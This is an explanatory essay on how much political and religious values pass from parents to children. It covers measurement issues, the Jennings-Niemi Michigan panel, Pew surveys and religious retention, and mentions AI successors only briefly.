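# How much values pass from parents to children, and what that implies for AI successors

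## What counts as passing on a value, and how it is measured

Children grow up to share some of their parents' political, religious and moral views and to drop others. Social scientists have tried since the 1930s to measure how much carries over, mostly by putting the same questions to parents and their children. Their findings now also bear on a debate about artificial intelligence, because some writers hold that ordinary generational turnover shows how much change in values people already accept. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* that our descendants would soon have had very different values from ours even without AI. How far children depart from their parents depends a good deal on what one counts as a value and which measure of likeness one uses.

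### Values, attitudes and affiliations

In the strict sense, a value is a broad and fairly lasting conviction about what matters, such as obedience, equality or security, that a person applies to many decisions. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of something specific, such as a policy, a politician or an ethnic group. An affiliation is an attachment to a particular organisation, such as a political party or a church.

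Researchers often use "values" for all three. In 1965 the University of Michigan interviewed 1,669 American high school seniors and, separately, 1,992 of their parents. *Family Structure and the Transmission of Political Values* (Jennings and Niemi, 1966) draws on those interviews. Its "political values" include party identification, opinions on four specific issues, ratings of eight social groups, and cynicism about politics. Few of these are values in the strict sense.

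Using "passing on a value" loosely can mislead, because children may resemble their parents much more in religious affiliation than in religious belief. Jennings and Niemi's 1968 article, *The Transmission of Political Values from Parent to Child*, reports contingency coefficients, which measure association between categories on a scale from 0 to a little below 1. The coefficient between parent and child was .88 for church membership and .34 for interpretation of the Bible.

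Parent-child similarity is how closely a child's measured value matches the parent's, whatever the cause, while transmission is similarity caused by the parent's influence on the child. Jennings and Niemi warned that a correlation does not establish transmission, since some outside influence may have affected both parent and child.

*How can you capture cultural dynamics?* (Kashima, 2014) sets out the standard terms for the routes of influence. Vertical transmission runs from parent to child, horizontal transmission between people of the same age, and oblique transmission from other members of the older generation. A boy might pick up a concern for the environment from his father, his classmates or his biology teacher, and his answer to a survey at eighteen would be the same in each case. The routes also overlap, because parents often choose their child's school and neighbourhood.

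One partial check is to match a parent with an unrelated child, which is called a pseudo-pair. Kashima describes a study that picked three strangers for each child: another child's father, another child's mother, and another child. The strangers' combined score correlated with the child's values about as strongly as the mother's did, and more strongly than the father's. So some of what looks like family resemblance is resemblance among people living in the same society at the same time.

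### Four measures of similarity

Percentage agreement is the share of pairs in which parent and child give the same answer. It is easy to understand, but it depends heavily on how many answers the survey offers. Jennings and Niemi placed parents and students on a seven-point scale from strong Democrat to strong Republican, and a third of the pairs matched exactly. When they merged the seven points into Democrat, Independent and Republican, 59% matched. Some of these matches would occur by chance. The published table implies that if the same parents and students were paired at random, about 17% would match on the seven-point scale and 35% on the three-point one. Percentage agreement also counts a small difference the same as a complete reversal, though parent and child identified with opposite parties in only about 7% of these pairs.

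For these reasons, most studies report a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. At 0, the parents' scores don't help predict the children's along a straight line. At 1, the children's scores line up perfectly with the parents'. A correlation reflects where people stand relative to their own generation, so it misses any shift of the whole generation. Different kinds of correlation give different numbers for the same families, so comparing two studies requires checking which kind each one used. For the party data, Jennings and Niemi reported a rank-order correlation of .47, while the more common product-moment correlation, which they gave in 1968, is .59.

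The regression slope is the number of points by which the child's expected score rises for each extra point on the parent's. It equals the product-moment correlation times the ratio of the children's standard deviation to the parents', so the two measures differ when one generation's opinions vary more than the other's. Jennings, Stoker and Bowers (1999), in *Politics Across Generations*, followed the 1965 families through four surveys over thirty-two years. They chose slopes because the distribution of answers changed so much. They also rescaled every question from 0 to 1, so a slope of .5 means that children whose parents are at opposite ends of the scale are, on average, half the scale apart.

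Lastly, one can compare the generations' averages, which requires no matching of parents with their own children.

Five imaginary families show how much the results of these measures can differ. The parents score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a scale where a higher number means more liberal.

| What happens to the children | Children's scores | Exact agreement | Correlation | Slope | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
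| Each is one point more liberal | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0% | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Each moves halfway to the middle | 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4 | 20% | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The same scores land in different families | 5, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If every child scores one point more liberal than their parents, the correlation between parents and children is perfect, but no child agrees with a parent. If this went on for generations, the society could end up far from where it began while every measured correlation stayed at 1. If instead the children as a group have the same scores as the parents, but in different families, a poll would show no change even though no family has kept its views.

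Two generations can have similar average attitudes even when children's attitudes only weakly resemble their own parents'. In 1965, Jennings and Niemi asked parents and students to rate eight groups, including Catholics, labor unions and big business, on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. The two generations' mean ratings differed by 2.2 points on average and never by more than five. The correlation between parents' ratings and their own children's ranged from .12 for big business to .36 for Catholics. Parents gave big business an average of 64 and students gave it 63, but a parent's rating was a very weak predictor of their own child's.

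### From a correlation to odds

For scores that follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, a correlation *r* converts into a plain probability. The chance that parent and child fall on the same side of the median, each judged against their own generation, is

P = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

with the arcsine in radians. The reasoning is geometric. Put both scores in standard units and write the child's as *r* times the parent's plus √(1 − *r*²) times an independent random part. Now plot each family as a point, with the parent's score on one axis and the random part on the other. Because both are normal and independent, the cloud of points is equally dense in every direction from the centre. One line through the centre separates parents above the median from parents below it, another line does the same for children, and the angle between the two lines is arccos(*r*). Parent and child fall on opposite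 sides only if their point lies in one of the two wedges between the lines. Those wedges take up arccos(*r*)/π of the circle, and what remains is the formula above.

A correlation of 0.1 gives 53%, compared with 50% by chance. A correlation of 0.3 gives about 60%, 0.5 about 67%, 0.7 about 75% and 0.9 about 86%. The 1965 thermometer ratings give roughly 54% for big business and 62% for Catholics. These two figures are rough because respondents with no particular feeling all gave a 50.

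Many parents are close to the median, so a small difference in views can put their children on the other side of it. Parents with more distinctive views are more likely to have children on the same side. At a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 72% for a parent one standard deviation above the average and about 88% for a parent two standard deviations above. The formula does not suit churches or other categories that have no order. It also does not measure shifts across a whole generation, so the imaginary children who were all one point more liberal would score 100%.

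### Children's reports and noisy questions

Interviewing only the child, and asking what the parents think, is cheaper than interviewing both. But it tends to make families look more alike than they are, since a child who is unsure of a parent's opinion may assume it matches their own. Jennings and colleagues note that early confidence in parental influence relied on such second-hand accounts, and that estimates fell appreciably when researchers interviewed both generations independently. Boonen, Quintelier and Hooghe (2017), in *The Difference Between Self-Reported and Perceived Survey Measures*, draw the same distinction for voting intentions within families.

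In *Value attributions and value transmission between parents and children*, parents reported their own values and the ones they were trying to instil, and children reported their own values and what they thought their parents were aiming for. The values each generation attributed to the other correlated more strongly than their actual values did. Parents' behaviour also had more effect on whether children believed their parents shared their values than on whether the two really agreed. A study that relies on children's reports could therefore conclude that a parenting style passes on values when it only makes children feel that they agree with their parents.

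*The attribution and transmission of parent-youth attitudes during the launching stage*, a 1983 thesis, offers evidence on the other side. It surveyed 280 Virginia Tech students and both parents of each, and found that the students did not generally misperceive their parents' attitudes, while the parents tended to overestimate the gap between their own attitudes and their children's. But the thesis tested for misperception by comparing averages. If liberal students place their parents too far to the left and conservative students place theirs too far to the right, the errors cancel in the average but still inflate the correlation between students' attitudes and those they attribute to their parents. So the finding does little to support studies that ask only the child.

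Random error in the answers, by contrast, lowers the observed correlation. People misread questions, guess, or answer differently from one month to the next. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people. The observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If parents' and children's answers each have a reliability of .6, a true correlation of .5 appears as .3. In the terms used above, 67% becomes 60%.

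Dalton (1980), in *Reassessing Parental Socialization*, applied this idea to the 1965 interviews. He used a statistical method that combines several questions to estimate the attitude behind them, and found quite substantial agreement within families in areas besides party. This weakens Jennings and Niemi's claim that weak correlations allow one to say "with some assurance" that little transmission is going on, since the correlations may be weak only because the questions were poor.

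It is less clear how far to take the correction, because it treats all fluctuation as noise around a settled view, and some people have no settled view. Jennings and Niemi pointed out that a parent who wavers on an issue gives a child few clear cues, so there may be little to pass on. Jennings and colleagues later found that transmission was weak or absent where the parents' own answers had shifted from survey to survey, and often far stronger where they had held steady. They read this as a sign that clear cues matter, but the same pattern would appear if the shifting answers were just badly measured.

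### Age, period and cohort

Comparing generations is also difficult because age, cohort and period can all affect people's values. Young people may differ from old people because of their age, in which case they will change as they grow older. They may also differ because they belong to a different cohort, meaning people born in the same span of years, and may keep for life what they absorbed in youth. An event such as a war or recession may also change people of all ages at about the same time, which is called a period effect.

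*Assessing the effects of generation using age-period-cohort analysis*, from the Pew Research Center, reports that in January 2020, Americans in Generation Z and the Millennial generation were more likely than their elders to want the government to do more to solve problems. If that is a cohort effect, national opinion will move toward the younger generations' view as older people die, a process called cohort replacement. If it is an age effect, younger people will lose that view as they get older, and national opinion may hardly move.

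More data cannot separate the effects of age, calendar year and year of birth, because a person's age is always the current year minus the year of birth. The psychologist Julia Rohrer, in the LIFE Newsletter (2025), gives an invented example in which a score rises by 0.4 for each year of age, falls by 0.3 for each calendar year, and rises by 0.5 for each later year of birth. A researcher who follows the same people over time will see the score rise by 0.1 a year (0.4 − 0.3). A researcher who compares people of different ages on a single day will see it fall by 0.1 per year of age (0.4 − 0.5). Neither result is the true age effect of 0.4. The data would be exactly the same if ageing had no effect and each calendar year and each later year of birth added 0.1.

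Surveys alone can detect only departures from a steady trend. A sudden jump in one year among people of every age points to a period effect, provided that age, period and cohort do not interact. To separate these influences in a steady trend, researchers have to add an assumption. Rohrer (2025), in *Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects*, recommends stating it openly, for example that an outcome falls after a certain age, and then reporting the whole range of answers that remain possible. She does this for German attitudes to working mothers. Many statistical models build in an assumption without stating it, and Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, note that after hundreds if not thousands of articles there is little agreement on the right method.

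In studies of families, the difficulty of separating the effects of age, historical period and birth cohort mainly affects comparisons of averages. The high school seniors of 1965 were less willing than their parents to allow prayers in school, by up to 14 percentage points, and a single survey could not show whether they would move toward their parents' view as they aged. A uniform gap like this does not change the correlation within families, but the correlation will be lower if some children settle into adult opinions sooner than others. Comparing the generations at the same age removes the effect of age, but it takes decades. Jennings and colleagues did it by surveying the seniors' own children in 1997, when some of them were about eighteen. The two groups of eighteen-year-olds still belonged to different cohorts and were surveyed thirty-two years apart.

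## Party loyalty and political opinions

American children are more likely to share their parents' party than their parents' other political views. Opinions on policy match much less closely, and general attitudes to government hardly match at all. Political scientists found this in the 1965 interviews, and they followed the same families until 1997, which let them track the resemblance as the children grew older.

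### How the 1965 study worked

Before 1965 most researchers more or less assumed that the family strongly shaped people's politics. Herbert Hyman's book *Political Socialization* (1959) ranked it "foremost" among the influences on a person's political outlook. Among those who disagreed were Robert Hess and Judith Torney, who had studied elementary school children and concluded in 1965 that the public school mattered more. Jennings and Niemi thought the evidence for the family's influence was thin. The few earlier comparisons of parents and children used very limited samples, nearly all collected between 1930 and 1950, and other accounts relied on people's memories of their parents. High agreement between parents and children on party and voting had also encouraged scholars to assume high agreement on everything else.

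The University of Michigan drew 98 high schools at random, giving larger schools a better chance. Of these, 85 agreed to take part, and substitutes brought the total to 97. Interviewers tried to reach both parents of a random third of the students. For the rest, a random draw decided whether to approach the mother or the father, so that the parent more interested in politics could not volunteer. They interviewed at least one parent of 94% of the students and both parents of 26%. The sample's main gap is that it left out the roughly 26% of people that age who had already dropped out of school.

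### Strong on party, weak on most other things

Jennings and Niemi reported rank-order correlations between parents' and children's answers to the issue questions, the same measure that gave .47 for party identification. The correlation was .34 on whether the federal government should make sure that black and white children attend the same schools, .29 on prayer in public schools, and .13 on whether a legally elected Communist should be allowed to take office. It was .05, almost no relation, on whether someone should be free to make a speech against churches and religion.

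The biggest surprise was political cynicism, for which the correlation between parents and students was .12. Jennings and Niemi measured cynicism with five questions, such as whether the people running the government are crooked and whether they waste tax money. They had expected a strong match because earlier research suggested that children form basic feelings about authority at home, before school or the news can have much effect. About 21% of parents were in the most cynical of six groups, compared with 5% of students. Jennings and Niemi suspected that civics lessons, which praised the political system and avoided controversy, were a major reason for the difference.

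Few of these gaps came from rebellion. Only 38% of the seniors reported any important disagreement with their parents, and fewer than 15% of those, or under 6% of all seniors, said it concerned political or social matters. Many of the others presumably held different opinions from their parents without either side noticing.

Even party loyalty did not always pass from parent to child, and it passed less often from Republicans than from Democrats. With everyone sorted into Democrats, Republicans and independents, 66% of the children of Democrats shared their parent's party, compared with 51% of the children of Republicans. The seniors were also about 12 percentage points more likely than their parents to call themselves independent.

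### The same families over thirty-two years

In 1966 Jennings and Niemi left open the possibility that the children would come to share their parents' views once they had jobs and families. Jennings and colleagues could check this by following the original seniors, 935 of whom (56%) took part in all four surveys, in 1965, 1973, 1982 and 1997. Those who stayed were slightly more interested in politics and slightly more liberal than those who dropped out.

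The researchers compared the children's answers at each age with what their parents had said in 1965. For party identification, the slope was .56 at age 18, .31 at 26, .33 at 35 and .23 at 50. At 50 the children were about as old as their parents had been at the first interview, so a delayed return to the parents' party should have been visible by then. Most of the decline came between 18 and 26, when people's views are generally least stable.

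Parents and children apparently changed some of their opinions in similar ways after 1965. On school prayer, which had grown more contentious, the slope of children's 1982 answers was .28 against their parents' 1965 answers but .44 against their parents' 1982 answers, up from .35 in 1965. Jennings and colleagues took this as a hint that children inherit a general predisposition as well as particular opinions, though parents and children living through the same events might also move together for other reasons.

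In the 1997 survey, 768 of the former seniors' 1,435 children aged 15 and over returned questionnaires. This gave the researchers a second set of families, in which the original seniors were the parents. The table gives slopes for both sets.

| Measure | Late teens, 1965 | Late teens, 1997 | Mid-twenties, 1973 | Mid-twenties, 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party identification | .56 | .51 | .35 | .39 |
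| Presidential vote | .58 | .56 | .48 | .43 |
| School prayer | .35 | .39 | .30 | .44 |
| School integration | .35 | .11 | .21 | .16 |
| Big business versus labor unions | .07 | .27 | .17 | .36 |
| Tolerance of nonconformists | .13 | .23 | .18 | .20 |
| Political trust | .18 | .09 | .02 | .12 |

These are slopes, so they aren't comparable with the party correlations of .59 and .47. The two 1997 columns describe different young people, 203 in their late teens and 288 in their mid-twenties, so only the 1965 and 1973 columns show the same individuals moving away from their parents' views. With groups this small, differences of a few hundredths mean little. Still, the party figures for the two generations are very close, even though the seniors of 1965 came of age with the civil rights movement and Vietnam, and their children grew up in a very different period, after decades in which many observers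 thought family and party ties were weakening.

### What passes on best

Jennings and colleagues concluded that children most reliably pick up their parents' views of things that are concrete, arouse feeling, and stay in public life for a long time. The Democratic and Republican parties meet all three conditions. Elections bring them up every couple of years, and a child can learn which side the family is on without understanding any policy. Trust in government is more abstract, and events such as wars and scandals can change it for everyone.

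Other questions from 1997 mostly fit the pattern. Among those in their late teens, the parent-child slope was .61 for the difference between ratings of the two parties, .55 for Bob Dole versus Bill Clinton, and .53 for placing oneself as liberal or conservative. It was .49 for government aid to black Americans, .21 for a government guarantee of jobs, and .05 for legalising marijuana. Marijuana is a concrete subject, so concreteness alone is not enough to produce a strong link between parents' and children's views.

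Parents also seem to pass on their views more strongly on issues that are prominent while they are raising their children. Between 1965 and 1997, the parent-child slope for school integration fell from .35 to .11 as the issue became less central to national politics, and the slope for business versus unions rose from .07 to .27 as that division became more important.

Part of the ranking could come from measurement error in the survey questions. When Jennings and colleagues applied Dalton's correction for this error, party and religion still ranked above most other topics, but racial attitudes rose to about the same level as those two.

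Gender roles are a useful test because they are both political and personal. *Familial Origins of Gender Role Attitudes*, by Filler and Jennings, used 533 young people surveyed in 1997 whose mother and father had both answered. Across five measures, parents and children matched most closely on average in their ratings of Hillary Clinton, then the first lady. Partisan feeling strongly influenced those ratings. Agreement on the women's movement depended much more on which parent was compared with which child. A mother's rating accounted for about 17% of the variation in her daughter's, while a father's accounted for about 5% of the variation in his son's.

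### Why agreement between two parties looks so high

Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. parents pass along their religion and politics to their children* reports on a 2019 survey of 1,811 pairs of one parent and one teenager aged 13 to 17. Among parents who were Republican or leaned that way, 81% had a teenager who also did, and for Democratic parents the figure was 89%. Yet in a 2022 survey, only 16% of parents said it was extremely or very important to them that their children share their political views.

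Much of the gap between 89% and a slope of about .5 arises because the two figures measure agreement differently. If the two sides were equal in size, randomly paired parents and teenagers would agree half the time, but the slope would be zero. Assuming every teenager in Pew's survey chose one of the two sides, 89% of Democrats' children and 19% of Republicans' children were Democrats. Scoring a Democrat as 1 and a Republican as 0 gives a slope of .89 − .19, or .70.

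Counting sides also leaves out how strongly people feel. If all parents were strong partisans and every child merely leaned toward the parent's party, agreement on sides would be 100%. But on the seven-point scale, parents six steps apart would have children only two steps apart, a slope of .33.

Jennings and Niemi's full table allows the 1965 interviews to be counted Pew's way. With leaners included, 78% of Democratic parents and 65% of Republican parents had a high school senior who shared their party. Leaving out seniors who leaned to neither party raises these figures to 87% and 74%. Pew's figures are higher, but how much higher depends on whether those seniors are counted. Pew's teenagers were also at an age when most live with their parents, and in the Michigan panel much of the resemblance between parents and children disappeared in the eight years after high school.

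Stricter tests give lower estimates of transmission. PsyPost's *Most parents do not successfully transmit their political values to their children* describes an analysis of 4,852 parent-child pairs that also accounted for whether children knew their parents' party.

Agreement between parents and children is harder still to measure in countries with many parties. If eight parties were the same size, random pairs would agree only one time in eight, and a child who moved from one left-wing party to a similar one would count as a complete mismatch. A raw percentage from such a country therefore cannot be compared with an American one. Research in stable European democracies has generally found, as in the United States, that most young people who have a party preference share it with their parents. However, Jennings and colleagues note that the rate of agreement varies with the party system, citing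 a 1992 comparison by Anders Westholm and Richard Niemi.

### Has polarisation strengthened the match?

Since the mid-1980s, Americans who identify with a party have come to dislike the other party much more. If children pick up strong, emotional loyalties most easily, parents and children should now match more closely on party. The parent-child slopes for party identification had not risen by 1997, but later surveys show closer matches.

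*The Home as a Political Fortress* (Iyengar, Konitzer and Tedin, 2018) compares the 1965 families with a 2015 survey of 530 parents and their children aged 18 to 27. In the later survey, 74.2% of parent-child pairs fell into the same category of Democrat, independent or Republican. The usual figure for 1965 is 59%, but that counts people who leaned towards a party as independents. Counting them with the party they favoured raises the 1965 figure to 69%. The increase could therefore be about fifteen points or about five.

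Even five points would be notable, because the 2015 children were older than the seniors of 1965 and had had more time to move away from their parents' views. But the sample may overstate agreement. The polling company YouGov paid members of its panel five dollars to recruit a child, and parents who are on bad terms with their children probably recruited fewer of them. Iyengar and colleagues found that family members resemble each other much less in personality and lifestyle than in politics. They attribute the closer match between generations largely to couples, who now agree on party more often and so raise their children with one set of views.

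Tyler and Iyengar (2022), in *Learning to Dislike Your Opponents*, report a larger change. They compared a 1980 telephone survey of Wisconsin families (children aged 10 to 17) with a 2019 national online survey (children aged 11 to 17). Among children of Democratic or Republican parents, the share with the parent's party rose from 56% to about 81%. But the 1980 figure is a low starting point, since the comparable share in 1965 was about 74% with leaners included. Wisconsin may not have represented the country in 1980, and the children surveyed there were younger than the high school seniors.

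Tyler and Iyengar also asked parents and children how often they could trust each party to do what is right, on a scale from 1 to 5. They subtracted trust in the Republicans from trust in the Democrats and regressed the child's score on the parent's. The slope rose from .23 in 1980 to .74 in 2019. Some of the rise may be a statistical artifact, because random error in parents' answers lowers the slope most when parents differ little from one another, as was probably the case in 1980. But the children's own answers also changed. Their average trust in the opposing party fell from 3.14 to 2.01, nearly to the level of adults, and 11-year-olds were already about as polarised as 17-year-olds.

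The likeness does not show that parents caused the hostility. Tyler and Iyengar acknowledge that friends, or neighbourhoods where nearly everyone supports the same party, may have mattered. *Listen to Me*, a survey of 1,048 American parents and their middle-school children, suggests that communication at home matters. Pairs who judged each other's politics accurately were much more likely to agree, especially in how polarised they were. But a child who assumes that a parent thinks as they do will be right whenever the two agree, so some of that accuracy may result from agreement rather than cause it.

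## Religious belief and affiliation

American teenagers share their parents' religion about as often as their parents' party. In Pew Research Center's 2019 survey of parents and teenagers, 82% of Protestant parents had a Protestant teenager, 81% of Catholic parents had a Catholic one, and 86% of parents with no religion had a teenager with none. How much parents cared about passing on their beliefs seemed to make little difference. In 2022, 70% of white evangelical parents said it was extremely or very important that their children share their religious beliefs, compared with 8% of parents with no religion. Yet 80% of evangelical parents in the 2019 survey had an evangelical teenager, slightly below the 86% match among parents with no religion. Much of this similarity disappears in early adulthood, as it does for party.

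### How many keep their childhood religion

A retention rate is the share of people raised in a religion who still belong to it later. In a 2015 survey by Pew Research Center, 79% of adults raised Protestant were still Protestant, 62% of those raised Catholic were still Catholic, and 62% of those raised without a religion still had none. These figures cover only people raised with a single religion at home or with none.

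*Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?* (Alper, Tevington and colleagues, 2025) uses a 2023–24 survey of 36,908 US adults. It reports that 56% still identify with their childhood religion, 35% have changed, and 9% grew up with no religion and still have none. Most of the change is away from religion. About 20% of all adults grew up in a religion and now have none, 10% moved from one religion to another, and only 3% grew up with none and now have one.

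In a follow-up survey in 2025, 85% of the people who had changed affiliation said they did so by age 30, including 46% who did so as children or teenagers. Among those who left religion altogether, 53% said they left before they were 18, as did about three in ten of those who moved to another religion. These two groups of early leavers make up roughly one in six Americans who grew up in a religion. That is close to the 18% or 19% of Protestant and Catholic parents whose teenager did not share their affiliation in 2019. Just over a third of adults who grew up in a religion have left it, so slightly more than half of them left after age 17.

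Retention in the 2023–24 survey was 82% for Hindus, 77% for Muslims, 76% for Jews, 73% for people who grew up with no religion, 70% for Protestants, 57% for Catholics, 54% for Latter-day Saints and 45% for Buddhists. The drop among Protestants since 2015, from 79% to 70%, may not be a real trend, because the later survey, unlike the earlier one, included people from mixed homes. The rise among people who grew up with no religion, from 62% to 73%, is harder to explain that way.

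People raised in more religious homes are more likely to keep their childhood religion. Alper and colleagues scored childhood homes on churchgoing, religious activities and how often parents talked about religion. Of people from the most religious homes, 82% kept their religion, compared with 47% from the least religious. But the scores rely on adults' memories of childhood, and people who have left a religion may remember their homes as less religious than they were.

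### Why estimates of switching differ

*Around the World, Many People Are Leaving Their Childhood Religions* (Lesage, Starr and Miner, 2025) compared 36 countries. Half of South Korean adults no longer identified with the religious group they grew up in, as did 36% of Dutch adults, 28% of Americans and 21% of Brazilians. In India, Israel, Nigeria and Thailand, at least 95% of adults still identified with their childhood group.

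The American figure of 28% comes from the same survey as the 35% that Alper and colleagues report, but the two reports define switching differently. Lesage and colleagues treat Christianity as a single religion, so they do not count a Catholic who becomes a Protestant. Alper and colleagues do, because they treat Protestants, Catholics, Orthodox Christians and Latter-day Saints as separate groups. Neither report counts a Methodist who becomes a Baptist. Catholics who became Protestants make up 4% of American adults and Protestants who became Catholics make up 1%, which accounts for most of the seven-point difference.

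Broad categories can also hide a loss of belief. An Israeli woman raised in a strictly observant family who gave up every observance would still count as having kept her religion if she called herself Jewish. Luria (2024), in *The distance between the religious values of parents and those of children*, studied 142 Israeli families in which one or both parents were Modern Orthodox (strict in observing Jewish law but less separate from modern life than the ultra-Orthodox). Their children, aged 18 to 25, held weaker religious values than the religious parents hoped to pass on. The gap was larger when the other parent was secular. Most of the families answered advertisements at universities, so they may not be typical of the country.

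High retention can also reflect pressure from outside the family. Pew Research Center's *Globally, 1 in 10 adults under 55 have left their childhood religion* covers 117 countries and territories. It puts retention at 99% for both Hindus and Muslims, 93% for people with no religion, 83% for Christians and 78% for Buddhists. Algeria, Brunei, Egypt and Malaysia penalise people who leave Islam for another religion, and many Indian states have laws against conversion. Where nearly everyone has the same religion, most of the match between parents and children would occur by chance, so a 95% retention rate is a poor measure of what parents contribute.

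### Non-religion passes on more easily in Britain

Voas and Crockett (2005), in *Religion in Britain*, used two long-running British surveys to test whether people were keeping their beliefs while giving up church. They found that belief had declined at the same rate as affiliation and attendance. Only about half of parents' religiosity passed to their children, while parents with no religion almost always had children with none.

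In *A lost generation* (2018), Voas recalls suggesting in 2005 that institutional religion in Britain had a half-life of one generation. By his account, churchgoing, religious affiliation and the sense that belief matters all fall by about half from parents to children. In surveys from 2015 and 2016, nearly three-quarters of people aged 75 and over identified as Christian, compared with a quarter of those aged 18 to 24. These groups are about two generations apart, and halving three-quarters twice gives about a fifth, so the rule fits reasonably well. It fits the Church of England less well, because 43% of people aged 75 and over in England called themselves Anglican, but fewer than 5% of adults under 35 did.

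Part of the reason may be that religious parents don't try very hard to pass on their faith. Voas reports that only 36% of people who called religion very important in their lives listed faith among the qualities children should learn at home, and only 10% of those who called it quite important did. Children usually need some teaching to become religious. Muslim families in Britain are an exception to the half-life, which Voas attributes to the importance of faith and identity to them.

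This asymmetry does not appear everywhere. In the 2015 American survey, Protestant parents passed on their affiliation more often than parents with no religion did. Alper and colleagues found that 46% of Americans aged 65 and over who grew up without a religion now have one, compared with 20% of those under 30, though older people have also had longer to change. In Hungary, according to Lesage and colleagues, nearly two people raised without a religion have taken one up for every person raised with a religion who now has none. Children raised without a religion are probably most likely to stay that way when the people around them have none either.

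### Mixed marriages

About one in five American adults grew up with parents of different religions, or with one religious parent and one who had no religion. Pew Research Center reports how these people identified as adults:

| Parents | Now Protestant | Now Catholic | Now no religion | Now another religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protestant and no religion | 56% | 3% | 34% | 7% |
| Catholic and no religion | 20% | 32% | 42% | 5% |
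| Protestant and Catholic | 38% | 29% | 26% | 7% |

Around 30% of children with one Catholic parent became Catholic, compared with 62% of children with two. When one parent was Catholic and the other had no religion, the most common single outcome was no religion, although just over half of the children became some kind of Christian. Some of the difference probably comes from the parents themselves, since people who marry outside their religion may already have been less committed to it.

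Children with one Protestant and one Catholic parent more often take the mother's religion than the father's. According to Christianity Today (2016), 38% of those with a Catholic mother and a Protestant father became Catholic and 29% Protestant. With a Protestant mother and a Catholic father, 49% became Protestant and 14% Catholic. Mixed religious backgrounds are becoming more common. Of Americans born before 1946, 87% grew up with a single religious background, compared with 73% of millennials.

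### Warm fathers and grandparents

The sociologist Vern Bengtson began surveying about 2,000 members of some 360 Southern California families in 1970, and the study continued until 2005. According to Deseret News (2013), about seven in ten young adults shared their parents' religious tradition in 1970, and about six in ten did in 2005. Bengtson had expected a much larger fall, given the rise in divorce and the decline in churchgoing. He concluded that families had lost little of their influence.

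That conclusion depends on which families one looks at. Cimino (2013), in *Family transmission of religion still holds strong in US*, reports that the match between parents and children slipped from 70% to 62% among evangelicals. It fell by more than 27 percentage points among mainline Protestants, whose denominations are older and generally more liberal, and by 41 among Catholics. Bengtson also cited the correlation between how religious parents and children said they were, which was higher in 2005 than in 1970, but a correlation doesn't show whether a whole generation became more or less religious than its parents.

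Bengtson's best-known finding is that young adults who felt close to their father were more likely to have kept the family's religious tradition (67%, compared with 51% of those who did not feel close). Closeness to mothers mattered less. In *Families of faith* (Frykholm, 2013), Bengtson said he did not know why.

The causation could also run the other way. Saylor (2023) notes that the survey in *Families and Faith* asked grown children how close they felt to each parent "these days". A son who has left his father's church may have grown distant from him because he left. Bengtson's own departure from his family's evangelical faith strained his relationship with his mother for the rest of her life.

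About four in ten grandparents and grandchildren in the study shared a religious tradition. Silverstein, in *Religious Continuity and Discontinuity in Three-Generation Families*, used the same study to separate the influence of grandparents from that of parents. He compared grandparents surveyed in 1971, parents surveyed in 1988 and 565 grandchildren surveyed in 2005. When a parent's religiosity was one standard deviation higher, the grandchild's was .38 of a standard deviation higher on average. The direct effect of a grandparent was .10, and a further .12 passed through the parent. Grandparents' influence was stronger when the parents were religious themselves, when they had stayed married, and when the grandchild had seen more of the grandparents in childhood. Some of the grandparents' direct effect may come from measurement error. If a parent's answers measure the family's religiosity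 imperfectly, the grandparent's answers will help to predict the grandchild's even if the grandparent had no direct influence.

Bengtson told Frykholm that Americans with no religion mostly come from non-religious families, and in his sample nearly six in ten unaffiliated young adults had unaffiliated parents. National figures from Alper and colleagues differ. About 29% of adults have no religion, but only 9% of all adults both grew up without one and still have none, so about two-thirds of Americans with no religion grew up with one. The two findings are not strictly comparable, because a parent with no religion may still have sent a child to Sunday school. But Bengtson's sample came from one region, so the national figures are a better guide to the whole country.

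He was more doubtful about belief than about affiliation. He said agreement with specific statements of belief was the religious trait least likely to pass from parent to child. But he had only a few questions about belief, written in 1970, and suspected that young people no longer understood them.

### Religious decline in stages

Stolz, de Graaf and colleagues (2025) look at whole cohorts in *The three stages of religious decline around the world*, and argue that countries lose religion in a regular order. People first stop attending worship, then later cohorts stop regarding religion as very important, and still later ones stop identifying with a religion at all. They attribute this order to the effort involved, since going to worship every week takes time and calling oneself a Christian takes none. They also suggest that as medicine and the welfare state meet needs that religion used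 to meet, parents may go on teaching religion but stop practising it, and that children are more convinced by what their parents do than by what they teach.

Surveys from 111 countries measured weekly worship, the importance of religion and affiliation. The gaps between adults under 40 and those aged 40 and over vary with how religious the country is. In Senegal, one of the more religious countries, the generations differ only in attendance. Countries in the middle tend to have gaps on all three measures. In Denmark, one of the least religious, the generations differ mainly in whether they have a religion. A second set of surveys, from 58 countries, showed the same pattern.

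These are mostly snapshots that treat countries at different levels of religiosity as different moments in history. The gaps between young and old could also come from aging rather than generational change. The order in which the gaps appear also partly follows from how common each behavior is. Weekly worship is less common than affiliation nearly everywhere, and young and old cannot differ much on something that almost everyone or almost no one does. Gaps in attendance will therefore tend to appear in fairly religious countries and gaps in affiliation in secular ones, whether or not any country moves from one stage to the next.

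Stolz and colleagues also followed 17 countries over time, using surveys from 1981 to 2022. They found the same order and estimated that the whole process takes nearly 250 years. That estimate extrapolates from about forty years of data and assumes that every country moves at the same pace, and the researchers advise caution. In South Africa, all three measures rose. Russia, Serbia and other formerly communist countries with Orthodox or Muslim majorities do not fit the pattern, which the researchers attribute to religious revival after communist repression. Muslim-majority countries have shown only the first two stages so far. Under the theory, very religious countries with no age gap have not yet started the process, and several revivals are temporary, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

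Scholars' own beliefs may affect how they judge evidence on secularisation. *The Faith Factor* (Rainero, Stolz and Luijkx, 2026) found that religious researchers tend to report less support for secularisation and secular researchers more, and that research methods and study quality did not explain the difference.

### A pause in the United States

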